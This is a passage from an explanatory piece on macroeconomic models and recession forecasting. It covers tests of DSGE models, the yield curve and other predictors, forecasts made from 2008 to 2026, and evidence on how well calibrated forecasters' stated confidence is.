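The statisticians McDonald and Shalizi ran two simple tests on the model. In the first, they used it to generate artificial data with known parameters, then tried to recover those parameters from the data. They repeated this 100 times with up to 275 years of data, starting each search at the correct answer. Many of the estimates were still wrong. The estimate of how strongly people's willingness to work responds to wages was about 93 per cent too low. (Mulligan's estimate for benefits depends on the same kind of parameter.) Forecasts stopped improving after about a century of data. McDonald and Shalizi think accurate estimates would require thousands of years of data from an economy that never changed.

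In the second test, the researchers gave the model the right data under the wrong names. They might label hours worked as "inflation" and investment as "hours worked", for example. The model uses seven data series, which can be arranged in 5,040 orders, only one of which is correct. The researchers fitted the model to about 50 years of data in every order, then compared its forecasts for the next 51 quarters, up to the end of 2018.

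McDonald and Shalizi tested a macroeconomic model by swapping the data series it was given, so that it treated one variable as another. On one measure of forecast error, 38 per cent of the wrong arrangements did better than the correct one, and on another 51 per cent did. If the labels made no difference, about half should do better. In one of the best versions, the model treated wages as output, output as inflation, inflation as consumption and consumption as wages. McDonald and Shalizi say it is hard to see how a model that captures anything essential about the economy could do so badly.

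The correct order did fit the earlier data better than any of the 5,039 wrong ones, once the priors were taken into account. This suggests that the labels matter to some extent, although economists chose the priors with the correct labels in mind, which gave that order an advantage. The forecasts also cover a single period that includes the recession, when the model predicted too mild a slump and too strong a recovery. A wrong order might have done better only because its forecasts were less optimistic. McDonald and Shalizi do not say that every DSGE model has these faults, and they invite economists to run the same tests on their own models.

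Researchers continue to find uses for the model. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) estimates an extended version from only 50 quarters of data (1947 to 1959) and uses it to generate artificial economic histories for training another model. The shocks don't need to be labeled correctly for this purpose, but any errors in how the estimated model describes the economy's movements will carry over into the histories.

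### What the models are good for

Anyone who asks what would have happened without a shock or a policy is using a model, even if it is only a hunch. A DSGE model makes the assumptions explicit and requires them to be consistent. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt estimate that each extra dollar of government spending in the 2009 stimulus raised GDP by up to $1.60, but each dollar of the cuts that began in 2011 lowered it by only about 90 cents. In the model, households expected the stimulus to end while interest rates were still at zero, but expected the cuts to continue after rates rose. They also knew that lower spending would eventually mean lower taxes. These differences are easy to overlook in an informal argument. With the model, a critic who doubts that households think so far ahead can see which assumption to change.

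Models can also show that a popular inference is mistaken. After 2009, companies advertised many more jobs, but unemployment fell less than earlier data suggested it would. Some economists concluded that the unemployed no longer had the skills employers wanted. The same pattern appears in Christiano and colleagues' model, even though its workers are as well suited to the available jobs as before. The usual relationship between vacancies and unemployment holds when as many people are losing jobs as finding them. That was far from true in the recession, and it takes time for so many unemployed people to find work even when vacancies are plentiful. The unemployed may still have lacked the right skills, but this pattern is not good evidence that they did.

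A few lines of algebra can show that point without 36 estimated parameters. Chari and colleagues prefer small models for this reason, accepting that they will fail to match much of the data. They want evidence about individual people or firms for every parameter they add. In Noahpinion's *How macro answered its critics* (2014), Smith noticed that more economists were building simple models of a single mechanism. He was also impressed by how fast the profession had responded to the complaint that its models left out finance. By 2014, nearly every new macroeconomics paper he saw included finance.

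The New York Fed's model, which includes finance, has also done reasonably well at forecasting. *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (Liberty Street Economics, 2018), a post by the economists who ran it, evaluates the model's forecasts from 2011 to early 2016. Its errors for GDP growth were about as large as those of two surveys of private forecasters. It was much more accurate on growth than the median projection of the officials who set interest rates, but less accurate on inflation up to two years ahead. In early 2011 those officials expected growth to exceed 4 per cent, as it had after earlier deep recessions. The model predicted a very slow recovery, which was much closer to what happened. The economists recorded these forecasts at the time, so they could not have adjusted the model to fit the outcome.

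The Smets–Wouters model has been compared with a version that differed only in having a financial sector. The version without one treated the recession as the result of temporary shocks and predicted a quick return to normal. When the recovery did not come, it attributed each shortfall to another temporary shock and kept predicting a quick recovery. Its growth forecasts were far worse than those of the version with a financial sector. Both versions could account for the past, because their shocks absorbed whatever the equations missed, but only the version with a financial sector predicted well what would happen next.

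The comparison is good evidence that the damage was long-lasting but weaker evidence that it came from finance, because households slowly paying off their debts would also have held back the recovery, as Jones and colleagues found. The test also covers only one recovery, and economists had added finance to their models after seeing the crisis. Liberty Street Economics concedes that most, if not all, DSGE models built before the crisis were useless for understanding many aspects of it.

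## How well recessions have been forecast

Economic forecasts are published before the outcome is known, so they can't be adjusted to fit it, as a model of 2008 can. Private firms and official bodies have published forecasts for dozens of countries over several decades, and they have usually failed to predict recessions. In 2022 and 2023, though, American economists made the opposite mistake and predicted a recession that did not happen.

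### A count across 63 countries

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 29 advanced and 34 emerging economies from 1992 to 2014. They counted as a recession any year in which a country's output fell, and found 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or 12 per cent.

This definition is simpler than the NBER's and has some odd results. It omits the American recession of 2001, because output was higher in 2001 as a whole than in 2000. It also counts the recession of 2007–2009 twice, once for 2008 and once for 2009.

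An and colleagues used the monthly consensus forecasts of the firm Consensus Economics as private forecasts, and those that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes each April and October as official ones. A forecast of negative growth counts as an alarm, and the alarm is false if output then grows. The last column for each group shows the share of its alarms that were right.

| Date of forecast | Private: recessions predicted, out of 153 | Private: false alarms | Private: alarms that were right | IMF: recessions predicted, out of 153 | IMF: false alarms | IMF: alarms that were right |
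|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% | 17 | 11 | 61% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 76% | 81 | 24 | 77% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 78% | 113 | 27 | 81% |

In April of the year before a recession, private forecasters predicted it only 3 per cent of the time. When they did predict a recession that early, they were right 38 per cent of the time. Random predictions would have been right about 12 per cent of the time, the share of all years that were recessions. But the forecasters made only 13 such predictions. By October of the recession year, they identified 77 per cent of recessions, but three-quarters of the year was over and they were mostly describing a slump that had already happened.

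Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well forecasts predict rare events. The private forecasts made in April of the year before the one being forecast were right about whether output would grow or shrink in 1,150 of the 1,306 cases. Predicting growth every time would have been right in 1,153.

Forecasters also missed the size of recessions. In April of the year before a recession, they expected growth of about 3 per cent for the recession year, which was almost 6 percentage points too high on average. Some error of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose an economy grows by 3 per cent in nine years out of ten and shrinks by 3 per cent in the tenth, and no one can tell beforehand which year will be the bad one. The best forecast is then 2.4 per cent every year, which is 5.4 points too high in a recession. Large errors in recession years therefore show that recessions are hard to foresee, but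 they don't show that forecasters were careless.

Forecasters' revisions are better evidence of an avoidable mistake, because one revision helped predict the next. That wouldn't happen if forecasters took in all the news as it came. When private forecasters cut a growth forecast by 1 point between October and April, they typically cut it by about another 0.35 points by the following October. For the IMF, the further cut was 0.21 points. The economist William Nordhaus had suggested in 1987 that people were too slow to adjust their forecasts to both good and bad news. In recession years the pattern was too weak to detect, because forecasters revised much faster, though still not fast enough.

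An and colleagues offer two other possible reasons for the misses. Forecasters may lack information, because data come late, models are poor or the event that sets off the recession is unpredictable. They may also have little incentive to predict a recession, because a wrong call could damage their reputation more than a correct one would improve it. To help choose between these explanations, An and colleagues looked at booms and found that forecasters missed them too. Even in December of a boom year, the average forecast was about 1.5 percentage points below actual growth. That fits a lack of information better than a fear of announcing bad news, though An and colleagues do not claim to have settled the matter.

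The IMF did no better than the private sector, and their errors had a correlation above 0.9. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems that recessions are hard to forecast, because both groups rely on the same official statistics and can read each other's forecasts. They may have shared a mistake that a more independent forecaster would have avoided.

The recessions are not independent cases either. Forty of the 153 happened in 2009, and none happened in 1994 or between 2004 and 2007. A forecaster who failed to foresee the global collapse could miss 40 recessions through a single error. Greece accounts for six, one for each year from 2008 to 2013, and the later years of a slump are easier to predict than the first.

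This clustering also makes it hard to tell whether forecasters have improved. By April of the year in which each recession occurred, private forecasters had predicted 25 of the 70 recessions up to 2003 and 59 of the 83 from 2008 onward. But nearly half of the later recessions occurred in 2009, and by that April the collapse had already been under way for six months.

### The recession that economists predicted for 2023

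American consumer prices rose by 9.1 per cent in the year to June 2022, and the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5 per cent in the spring of 2023. In October 2022 the economists in The Wall Street Journal's regular survey put the chance of a recession within a year at 63 per cent on average, up from 49 per cent in July. They expected output to shrink slightly in the first half of 2023 and employers to start cutting jobs. A Bloomberg Economics model that month put the chance at 100 per cent.

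It was reasonable to expect a recession, because higher interest rates discourage borrowing and spending, and earlier attempts to bring down high inflation had often ended in recession. Many respondents also thought the Federal Reserve would raise rates too far. Financial indicators also suggested a recession was likely. *The smoke signal is still burning* (FXStreet, March 2023) presented one model that put the chance of a recession within a year at 55 per cent and another, based only on the gap between ten-year and one-year bond yields, that put it at 91 per cent. Every time the first model's estimate had passed 50 per cent in the past, a recession had followed within a year.

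Output instead grew by almost 3 per cent in 2023, and unemployment stayed below 4 per cent. Inflation fell to 3.4 per cent by December, so the Federal Reserve got most of the reduction it wanted without the expected job losses. Part of the inflation had come from shortages during the pandemic, and as these eased, inflation could slow without a fall in demand. By May 2024, Oxford Economics' *Models show risks of US recession are at a two-year low* (2024) cited strong consumer spending and a tight labour market as reasons to expect further growth.

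A forecast of a 63 per cent chance of recession leaves a 37 per cent chance that none occurs, so one year without a recession cannot refute it. The errors of dozens of economists are also not dozens of separate failures, because they were all looking at the same inflation, rate increases and bond yields. The episode does weaken the idea that forecasters never dare to predict a recession, though they may find it easier when most of their colleagues are predicting one too.

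The 2023 forecast also shows how much the count of errors depends on the definition of a recession. The Journal's economists expected output to fall by only about a tenth of 1 per cent over the first half of the year. A dip that small would probably not have made output for the whole of 2023 lower than in 2022, so the best-known false alarm of recent decades would not have counted as a recession forecast under the rule that An and colleagues used.

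### The yield curve

Most of the financial indicators that gave a warning in 2022 were versions of the yield curve, the pattern of interest rates on government bonds of different lengths. Investors usually get a higher rate for lending to the government for ten years than for three months. When the ten-year rate is lower than the three-month rate, the curve is inverted. Phillips (2026), in *Why the Treasury yield curve is important*, reports that all eight inversions of this kind between 1969 and 2020 came before a recession. Counting the eighth as a successful forecast is generous, since investors in 2019 could not have known that a pandemic was coming.

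Estrella and Mishkin, in *The yield curve as a predictor of recessions in the United States*, showed how to turn the gap between the two rates, called the spread, into a probability. They used a probit model, fitted to American data from 1960 to early 1995. Their published figures correspond to this formula:

*probability of a recession a year from now* = Φ(−0.67 − 0.81 × *spread*)

The spread is the ten-year rate minus the three-month rate, in percentage points. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the number in brackets. It is 50 per cent at zero, about 16 per cent at −1 and about 84 per cent at +1. The table applies the formula to three dates.

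| Date | Spread | Number in brackets | Probability | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 1981 | −2.18 | 1.10 | 86% | Recession |
| Third quarter of 1994 | 2.74 | −2.89 | 0.2% | No recession |
| July 2026 | 0.78 | −1.30 | 10% | Not yet known |

For the last of these dates, the New York Fed's *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread* (2026) gives 15 per cent instead of 10. It uses the same spread but relies on data for 1959 to 2009, and the 15 added years of history account for the higher probability.

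Estrella and Mishkin also tested how well the yield curve would have forecast recessions in real time, by refitting the model each quarter with only earlier data. Indexes that combine several economic indicators did better than the curve one quarter ahead, but the curve beat both those indexes and share prices at two quarters or more. Its weakest successful warning came before the recession of 1990–91, when the estimated probability of a recession a year ahead reached only 25 per cent. Estrella and Mishkin considered this fairly strong because the probability normally stayed below 10 per cent when no recession was coming. An analyst who waits for 33 or 40 per cent, as many now do, would have missed that recession.

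Even then, the yield curve had a mixed record outside the United States. It predicted recessions very well in Germany and fairly well in Britain, but gave more false signals in France and Italy. More recently, Coe and Vahey (2025), in *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions*, tested American forecasts up to the end of 2023 and found that the spread still did relatively well at the longer horizons that professional forecasters cover, as did a measure of financial conditions.

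### The false alarm of 2022 to 2025

The three-month rate rose above the ten-year rate in November 2022 and stayed above it until 2025, but no recession followed. Refining the model did not always help. In 2025, researchers at the New York Fed added a variable showing whether changes in the spread came from short or long rates. They reported on Liberty Street Economics that this version gave higher probabilities than the simple one around past recessions, but it also put the chance of recession at the time at 75 per cent, down from 83 per cent earlier.

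One long false alarm can also change the recession probabilities a model gives for earlier years. The economist Menzie Chinn fitted a model that predicts recessions from the term spread and the short-term interest rate to data from 1960 to 2018, and counted any probability above 33 per cent as an alarm. The model caught every recession except the pandemic one, but gave a false alarm for 2024. *The Term Spread As Recession Predictor, Post-2024* (Chinn, 2026) refits the model with data up to August 2026. The refitted model still gives the false alarm and no longer catches the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09. A deep inversion with no recession after it weakens the estimated link between inversions and recessions, which lowers the probabilities for earlier years, when inversions were shallower.

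Chinn and Laurent Ferrara have looked for a variable missing from the model. Adding the term premium, the extra return investors want for tying up their money for longer, made little difference for the United States. They also tried adding the expected change in unemployment, since the Federal Reserve normally cuts rates when unemployment is likely to rise. That removed the false alarm but made the model miss the 2008–09 recession.

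The debt-service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, worked much better. Chinn's Econbrowser post *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) reports that adding it raised the model's fit from 0.26 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect. The model detected the 1990–91 and 2008–09 recessions and gave no false alarm for 2024. On this evidence, an inverted yield curve is dangerous mainly when borrowers are already struggling with their payments, which they were not in 2023.

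Adding the debt-service ratio to the simple model also removed the recession signal for 2024 in Germany, but not in Canada. Econbrowser's *What Did the German Term Spread Predict for 2024?* (2026) reports that the simple model gave Germany a 70 per cent chance of recession, and that adding the ratio brought this below the 40 per cent that Chinn and Ferrara used as their threshold. Econbrowser's *The Canadian Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026) shows that the simple model had missed Canada's 2008 recession, and that the model with the ratio still gave a false alarm for 2024.

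| Country | Yield curve alone | With expected unemployment | With the debt-service ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | False alarm for 2024 | No false alarm, but misses 2008–09 | No false alarm |
| Germany | False alarm for 2024 | False alarm for 2024 | No false alarm |
| Canada | False alarm for 2024 | – | False alarm for 2024 |

Chinn and Ferrara chose among these versions after they knew that no American recession had come, so the improvement is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, and the next inversion will be a fairer test. But Claudio Borio and colleagues had already recommended the debt-service ratio in 2020, and the American version does not signal a recession for 2024 even when fitted only to data from before that year.

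The German alarm may not have been false. An IMF economist has written that Germany went through "a pronounced recession during 2023–24", but neither the German Council of Economic Experts nor ECRI, a private institute that dates recessions, has declared one. Econbrowser's *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?* (2026) finds that the yield curve inverted in 2022 in every rich country in its sample except Japan, but that recessions did not consistently follow.

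Other indicators also failed in the same years. Oxford Economics reported that traditional leading indicators were performing poorly, and built new models that added data on confidence and the wider economy. Angry Bear's blog post *Rethinking the long leading indicators* (2026) tracks four series that usually turn down about a year before a recession. All four were negative between December 2024 and May 2025, but no recession had followed by June 2026.

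### Rising unemployment and credit booms

In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed a simple rule for sending money to households early in a recession. It triggers when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous twelve months. According to figures published at the time, unemployment in the United States was 4.0 per cent in May 2024, 4.1 per cent in June and 4.3 per cent in July. The average was 4.13 per cent, 0.53 points above the previous year's low of 3.6 per cent and just enough to trigger the rule.

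The rule had given its signal early in every American recession since 1970. It detects recessions that have begun instead of forecasting them, which is useful because the NBER announces its dates late. In 2024 it gave a false signal. Sahm warned that this might happen, because immigration had increased the number of people looking for work. Suppose a labour force grows from 160 million to 162 million while the number of people with jobs grows from 154 million to 155 million. Unemployment rises from 3.75 to 4.32 per cent, which is enough for a signal, even though a million more people have jobs.

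Rapid growth in credit and asset prices gives a much earlier warning. In *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), Robin Greenwood and three co-authors studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They looked for periods when three-year growth in household debt was in the top fifth of all cases and growth in house prices was in the top third, or when the same was true of business debt and share prices. In those periods, the chance that a financial crisis would begin within the next three years was about 40 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent in normal times.

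That is a large difference, and it counts against the view that financial crises come without warning. It is less helpful for forecasting recessions. A crisis follows the warning only 40 per cent of the time, and the three-year window leaves the date very uncertain. Many recessions also happen without a financial crisis, including the one in 2020. The study also covers the 2008 crisis, which had encouraged economists to look at credit booms.

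A government can benefit from acting on a warning of this kind even if it is usually wrong, because requiring banks to hold more capital during a credit boom costs far less than a crisis. But such a warning is of little use to a forecaster who has to say whether output will fall next year.

### Why a signal can predict without explaining

The yield curve predicted recessions for fifty years, but economists still disagree about why. The ten-year rate is roughly the average short-term rate that investors expect over the next ten years, plus the term premium. Suppose the short-term rate is 5 per cent, and investors expect it to stay there for one year and then average 3 per cent for nine. The ten-year average is 3.2 per cent, so with a term premium of 0.5 points the ten-year rate is 3.7 per cent, which is 1.3 points below the short-term rate. Estrella and Mishkin's formula gives a 65 per cent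 chance of recession for that spread.

But investors may expect lower rates either because they think a recession will force the central bank to cut, or because they think inflation will fall and the central bank will no longer need high rates. The formula gives 65 per cent for a spread of −1.3 in both cases. In most earlier inversions, recession and falling inflation came together. In late 2022 inflation was so high that investors had good reason to expect rate cuts even if the economy kept growing. This may be why the signal failed, although the failure could also have been bad luck.

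The yield curve might also help cause recessions. Phillips describes a theory that an inverted curve makes banks lend less, because they borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so the inversion reduces their profit on new loans. Estrella and Mishkin put more weight on monetary policy, since a central bank that raises short-term rates both flattens the curve and slows the economy, but they think investors' expectations matter too.

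These explanations differ over what would happen if a government tried to correct the curve. Suppose it sold enough ten-year bonds to push their rate above the three-month rate:

- If the inversion only reflected investors' fears, the sale would remove the warning but not the recession.
- If banks had stopped lending because their margins were too thin, the sale might help to prevent the recession.
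- If high interest rates were doing the damage, the sale would make things worse by raising long-term rates too.

Forecasters don't need to know why an inverted yield curve tends to precede recessions, as long as the curve keeps inverting for much the same reasons as before. According to *Monetary Policy, Inflation Outlook, and Recession Probabilities* (2022), a Chicago Fed article, the economists Eric Engstrom and Steven Sharpe found that the gap between the current three-month rate and the rate markets expected six quarters later predicted recessions better than the usual spread. Their measure does not use ten-year rates. That makes the theory about bank margins less likely, because those margins depend on what banks earn on long loans. It also suggests that the curve is useful because it reflects what investors expect the Federal Reserve to do soon.

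Similar questions apply to the other indicators. Rising unemployment is part of a recession, so it cannot explain why the recession began. The debt-service ratio would make sense as a cause in the household-debt account, but it also goes up when interest rates rise or incomes weaken, and either of those could cause the harm instead. The percentages from Greenwood and his co-authors would be the same whether credit booms are driven by easy lending, as Mian and Sufi believe, or by optimism, as Kaplan and colleagues believe.

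### Forecasts since the 2025 tariffs

In April 2025 the US government announced tariffs on imports from almost every country. Economists surveyed by The Wall Street Journal raised their average estimate of the chance of a recession within a year from 22 per cent in January to 45 per cent. Output had shrunk slightly in the first quarter, largely because companies rushed to import goods before the tariffs took effect, but it grew again in the second. By July the estimate had fallen to 33 per cent.

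Forecasters became more confident during 2025. The Daily Upside's *Economists are increasingly optimistic, surveys say* (2025) reports that the Journal's economists and members of the National Association for Business Economics had raised their growth forecasts by October, though they still worried about inflation and jobs. In the Philadelphia Fed's fourth-quarter survey (2025), professional forecasters put the chance of a fall in output that quarter at 22.9 per cent, down from 29.6 per cent three months earlier. In November, according to CP24's *Economists see slightly faster US growth, sticky inflation in 2026* (2025), economists expected unemployment to be about 4.5 per cent through 2026 and tariffs to account for between a quarter and almost three-quarters of a percentage point of inflation that year.

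There was no recession. These forecasts did better than those for 2023, since even in April 2025 the economists on average put the probability of a recession slightly below 50%. They were also reacting to tariffs announced in early April that the government soon partly reversed, so the outcome is little evidence of whether the original tariffs would have caused a recession.

The same uncertainty continued on a smaller scale in 2026. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), forecasters put the chance that output would fall that quarter at 17.9 per cent and raised their estimates for the following three quarters. In the *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), they lowered their estimates of the risk again. Output grew at an annual rate of 2.2 per cent in the second quarter and 4.3 per cent in the third.

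In the autumn, two versions of the yield curve moved in opposite directions. The gap between ten-year and two-year rates shrank to about 0.2 percentage points in September, which some investors took as a warning. Over the same weeks, the gap between ten-year and three-month rates, which has the better record of predicting recessions, widened to about 1 point. Phillips explains that two-year rates had risen because investors expected a strong economy to keep the Federal Reserve's rate high for longer. If that is right, the first gap shrank because investors were optimistic about the economy.

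Most forecasters expect growth to continue. *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (Chinn, 2026) describes the chance of a quarter of falling output as low. Oxford Economics is more worried. According to *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (Pringle, 2026), an article in Fortune, it thinks the economy is strong but looks increasingly late in its cycle, with hidden risks growing. The chief economists surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) expected moderate American growth and named armed conflict and falling asset prices among their main concerns.

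Even growth in the current quarter is hard to estimate. The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026), a model estimate updated with each new batch of data, put growth in the last quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent on 2 November. By 8 December it had fallen to 1.6 per cent, mostly without dramatic news. Both estimates are well above zero, but the drop of 2.1 percentage points in five weeks was more than the growth that remained.

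In December 2026 the Financial Times and Chicago Booth asked a panel of macroeconomists when the next American recession would start. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the most common answer was 2029 or later. This is only mildly reassuring, because forecasters also expected growth about a year before nearly all the recessions that An and colleagues counted. The panel named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession. Chinn points out that such a collapse might be hard to separate from a stock market crash, since technology companies make up a third to a half of the value of the S&P 500.

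## How sure forecasters say they are, and how often they are right

Economists can check a long run of recession probabilities against what happened, though one year without a recession does not show that a 63 per cent chance was wrong. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a recession at 20 per cent in each of 50 years. If about ten of those years have recessions, the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If 20 do, the forecaster was too confident that growth would continue. Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In the study of 63 countries, recessions occurred in 12 per cent of the years, so a forecaster who said 12 per cent every time would have been perfectly calibrated without ever warning of a recession.

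Ranges can be tested in the same way. If an economist gives an 80 per cent range for growth every year, growth should fall inside it in about eight years out of ten. If it falls inside in only five, the ranges are too narrow. Psychologists call this overprecision, and it is common in all sorts of people. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, note that ranges people feel 90 per cent sure of can contain the truth as little as half the time. Overprecision is different from optimism, because a range of 2 to 3 per cent is equally wrong whether growth turns out to be 0 or 5 per cent.

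### The New York Fed's forecasts for 2008 and 2009

Potter (2011), in *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, reviewed the forecasts he and his colleagues at the New York Fed had made. In October 2007 they predicted growth of 2.6 per cent for 2008. To judge how large an error to expect, he used David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip's study of the errors public and private forecasters made between 1986 and 2006. On that record, growth should have been within 1.3 points of the forecast 70 per cent of the time, which here meant between 1.3 and 3.9 per cent. When Potter wrote, the official estimate was −3.3 per cent, 5.9 points below the forecast.

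The first official estimate for 2008 had been only slightly negative, and three years of revisions made the forecast look much worse. Potter thinks unemployment is a fairer test because statisticians hardly revise it. In April 2008 the staff forecast the unemployment rate for the last quarter of 2009. Past errors suggested a 70 per cent chance that the forecast would be within 0.7 points of the actual rate, but it was 4.4 points too low, equivalent to more than six million people.

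If forecast errors follow a bell curve, about 70 per cent of them are smaller than one standard deviation. That puts the standard deviation here at about 0.7 points, and the miss was about six times as large. An error that big in that direction would happen about once in a billion forecasts, which is too rare for bad luck to explain the New York Fed's miss. As Potter says, the bell curve was the wrong assumption.

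Besides using past errors, the staff estimated the chances of recessions of different depths, measured by growth over the worst four consecutive quarters. The actual fall was 5 per cent by this measure, and until the autumn of 2008 the staff put the chance of one that deep at no more than 15 per cent. When they showed such a calculation to Robert Barro, a Harvard economist on their advisory panel, he pointed out that American share prices had fallen about as far as in countries that went through depressions. Taking that into account raised the chance to about 50 per cent. The probability depended heavily on which past cases the staff thought were comparable.

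### Why the calm years were a poor guide

Nearly all of the forecast errors in Reifschneider and Tulip's study came from the Great Moderation, the period from about 1984 to 2007 when American output and inflation fluctuated much less than they had before. The only recessions in those years, in 1990–91 and 2001, were mild, so the ranges based on those errors were bound to be narrow.

Ng and Tambalotti (2012), in *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, tested how much this mattered. They used a DSGE model of the kind central banks used before the crisis to forecast 2008 and 2009 from data up to the end of 2007. In one version, they assumed that future shocks would be about as large as those since 1984. In the other, they changed only the size of the shocks, which they measured from data going back to 1954.

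The central forecasts were similar, and both were far too optimistic. Actual growth was outside the model's 95 per cent range for about a year with the calm-period shocks, but it stayed inside the range, near the bottom, with the larger shocks, so the recession was then unlikely under the model rather than almost impossible.

The size of the shocks greatly affects the chance of a severe downturn. Suppose the central forecast is growth of 3 per cent and output instead shrinks by 3 per cent. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance of an outcome at least that bad is about 1 in 30,000 with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, but about 1 in 44 with a standard deviation of 3 points.

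Using the longer history would also have had a drawback, because the ranges would have been too wide for most of the previous two decades. Which history to use depends on why the economy had become calmer. Most economists credited some mixture of good luck, better monetary policy and changes in the economy's structure. If it was mostly luck, large shocks could return at any time. The forecasters' confidence therefore depended on the cause of the calm, which they could not determine from their data because 23 quiet years fit any of these explanations.

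Wider ranges would not have corrected the central forecast. Potter lists several mistakes that affected it. The staff played down the risk of a large fall in house prices because they had looked for convincing evidence that houses were overpriced and had not found it. Potter thinks much weaker evidence should have worried them. They also assumed that financial markets were efficient, and paid too little attention to the new kinds of mortgage finance. They understood by mid-2007 that a financial crisis was possible, but did not fully work out how it would affect jobs and output until 2008. He considers complacency the biggest failure, and in an interview published by the Yale Program on Financial Stability (YPFS, 2022) he recalled "too much confidence that we knew exactly what we were doing".

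### Good odds on a recession, poor odds on a deep one

Other forecasters knew that a recession was possible. In a survey of American business economists in late 2007, 60 per cent put the risk of a recession in 2008 at 30 per cent, and another 20 per cent put it at 50 per cent or more, according to Financial Planning's *Housing, Credit Markets to Slow GDP Growth to Only 1.5% in 4Q07* (2007). The economists thought the most likely triggers were tighter credit and a housing slump that spread to consumer spending, which are the main elements of the panic and household-debt accounts.

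The Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters is the best source for such probabilities, because it has asked economists at banks and other firms similar questions since 1968. Derby reports in *Philadelphia Fed Survey Predicts No Recession* that the survey's 50 respondents in early 2008 did not predict a contraction but put the chance of one at slightly below 50% in each of the year's first two quarters. On current data, output fell in the first quarter and rose in the second, so their odds look sensible.

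They did much worse at judging how bad the recession might get. Potter compared the survey with his own staff's assessment in April 2008 and found some evidence that the survey's respondents gave even less weight to a severe downturn than his staff did. A forecaster could therefore have been quite well calibrated about whether there would be a recession and badly wrong about the chance of a severe one.

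### Fifty years of stated confidence

The survey asks respondents to divide 100 per cent among several ranges of possible outcomes. For growth next year, an economist might put a 10 per cent chance on less than 1 per cent, 25 per cent on between 1 and 2, 50 per cent on between 2 and 3, and 15 per cent on anything higher. If the economist is well calibrated, the outcome should fall within the ranges given a 50 per cent chance about half the time.

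The Berkeley researchers Campbell and Moore checked 16,559 of these forecasts. On average, forecasters gave their favoured range a 53 per cent chance of being right, but it was right only 23 per cent of the time. When they were 100 per cent sure, they were right two-thirds of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). More experienced forecasters were right more often, but they were also more confident, so they were no better calibrated.

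Campbell and Moore split their data into two halves, which lets researchers look for patterns in one half and check them in the other. According to a summary of the study, *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), there was little sign of an optimistic bias. Some forecasts were too high and others too low, so averaging them cancels part of the error.

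The sample is less informative than its size suggests, because one surprise, such as the pandemic, makes most forecasters wrong at once. Revisions to GDP can also move the outcome from one narrow range to the next. But *The Calibration of Probabilistic Economic Forecasts* compared professional forecasts with both early and revised figures and found strong evidence of poor calibration for recessions and inflation.

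Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author object on philosophical grounds to treating narrow ranges as a mistake, because people want estimates to be informative as well as accurate. The United Kingdom certainly has between 1 million and 1 billion people, but "between 60 and 80 million" is a more helpful answer, even though it is more likely to be wrong. This preference for informative answers may explain why people choose narrow ranges when they set the width themselves. It is a weaker explanation for responses to the Philadelphia Fed's survey, in which forecasters only assign probabilities to ranges set in advance.

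The New York Fed economist Marco Del Negro and two co-authors reached a more favourable conclusion about short-term forecasts in *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024). They compared forecasters' errors on growth and inflation between 1982 and 2022 with the uncertainty the forecasters had expressed. But one to two years ahead, the average squared error was two to four times what that uncertainty implied. If a forecaster's standard deviation was 1 point, the typical error was therefore between 1.4 and 2 points. With bell-curve errors, a range meant to contain the outcome 70 per cent of the time would contain it only 40 to 54 per cent of the time.

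The forecasters were slightly underconfident when predicting less than a year ahead. The evidence of overconfidence is weaker for inflation than for growth, where it is clear only at the longest horizons. These results can be reconciled with Campbell and Moore's because the two studies measured different things. A forecaster who puts too much probability on one range, but also gives some probability to extreme outcomes, can look overconfident in Campbell and Moore's test and about right in Del Negro's.

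Respondents also disagree widely about how uncertain the future is. For next year's growth, some give forecasts with a standard deviation below 1 percentage point and others above 2, so they cannot all be right about how predictable the economy is. The differences between respondents are larger than any change in the average standard deviation over four decades, including its doubling when the pandemic began.

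People can learn to be well calibrated. In his 2019 speech *Models only get you so far*, Potter drew on a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran to improve political forecasting. Thousands of people predicted the outcomes of hundreds of events over three years, and they were overconfident by only about 3 per cent. Economists get regular feedback on their growth forecasts too, but recessions come only every few years, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes about the most costly events.

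### Why forecasts change slowly

Overconfidence does more harm when forecasters are slow to change their minds, and in the study of 63 countries, one cut in the average forecast tended to follow another. That fits Nordhaus's idea that people are slow to absorb news. But this evidence comes from averages, and studies of individual forecasters find nearly the opposite. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports that individuals revise their forecasts too much, for several economic variables and in both the euro area and the United States. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, think this happens because forecasters trust their own information too much.

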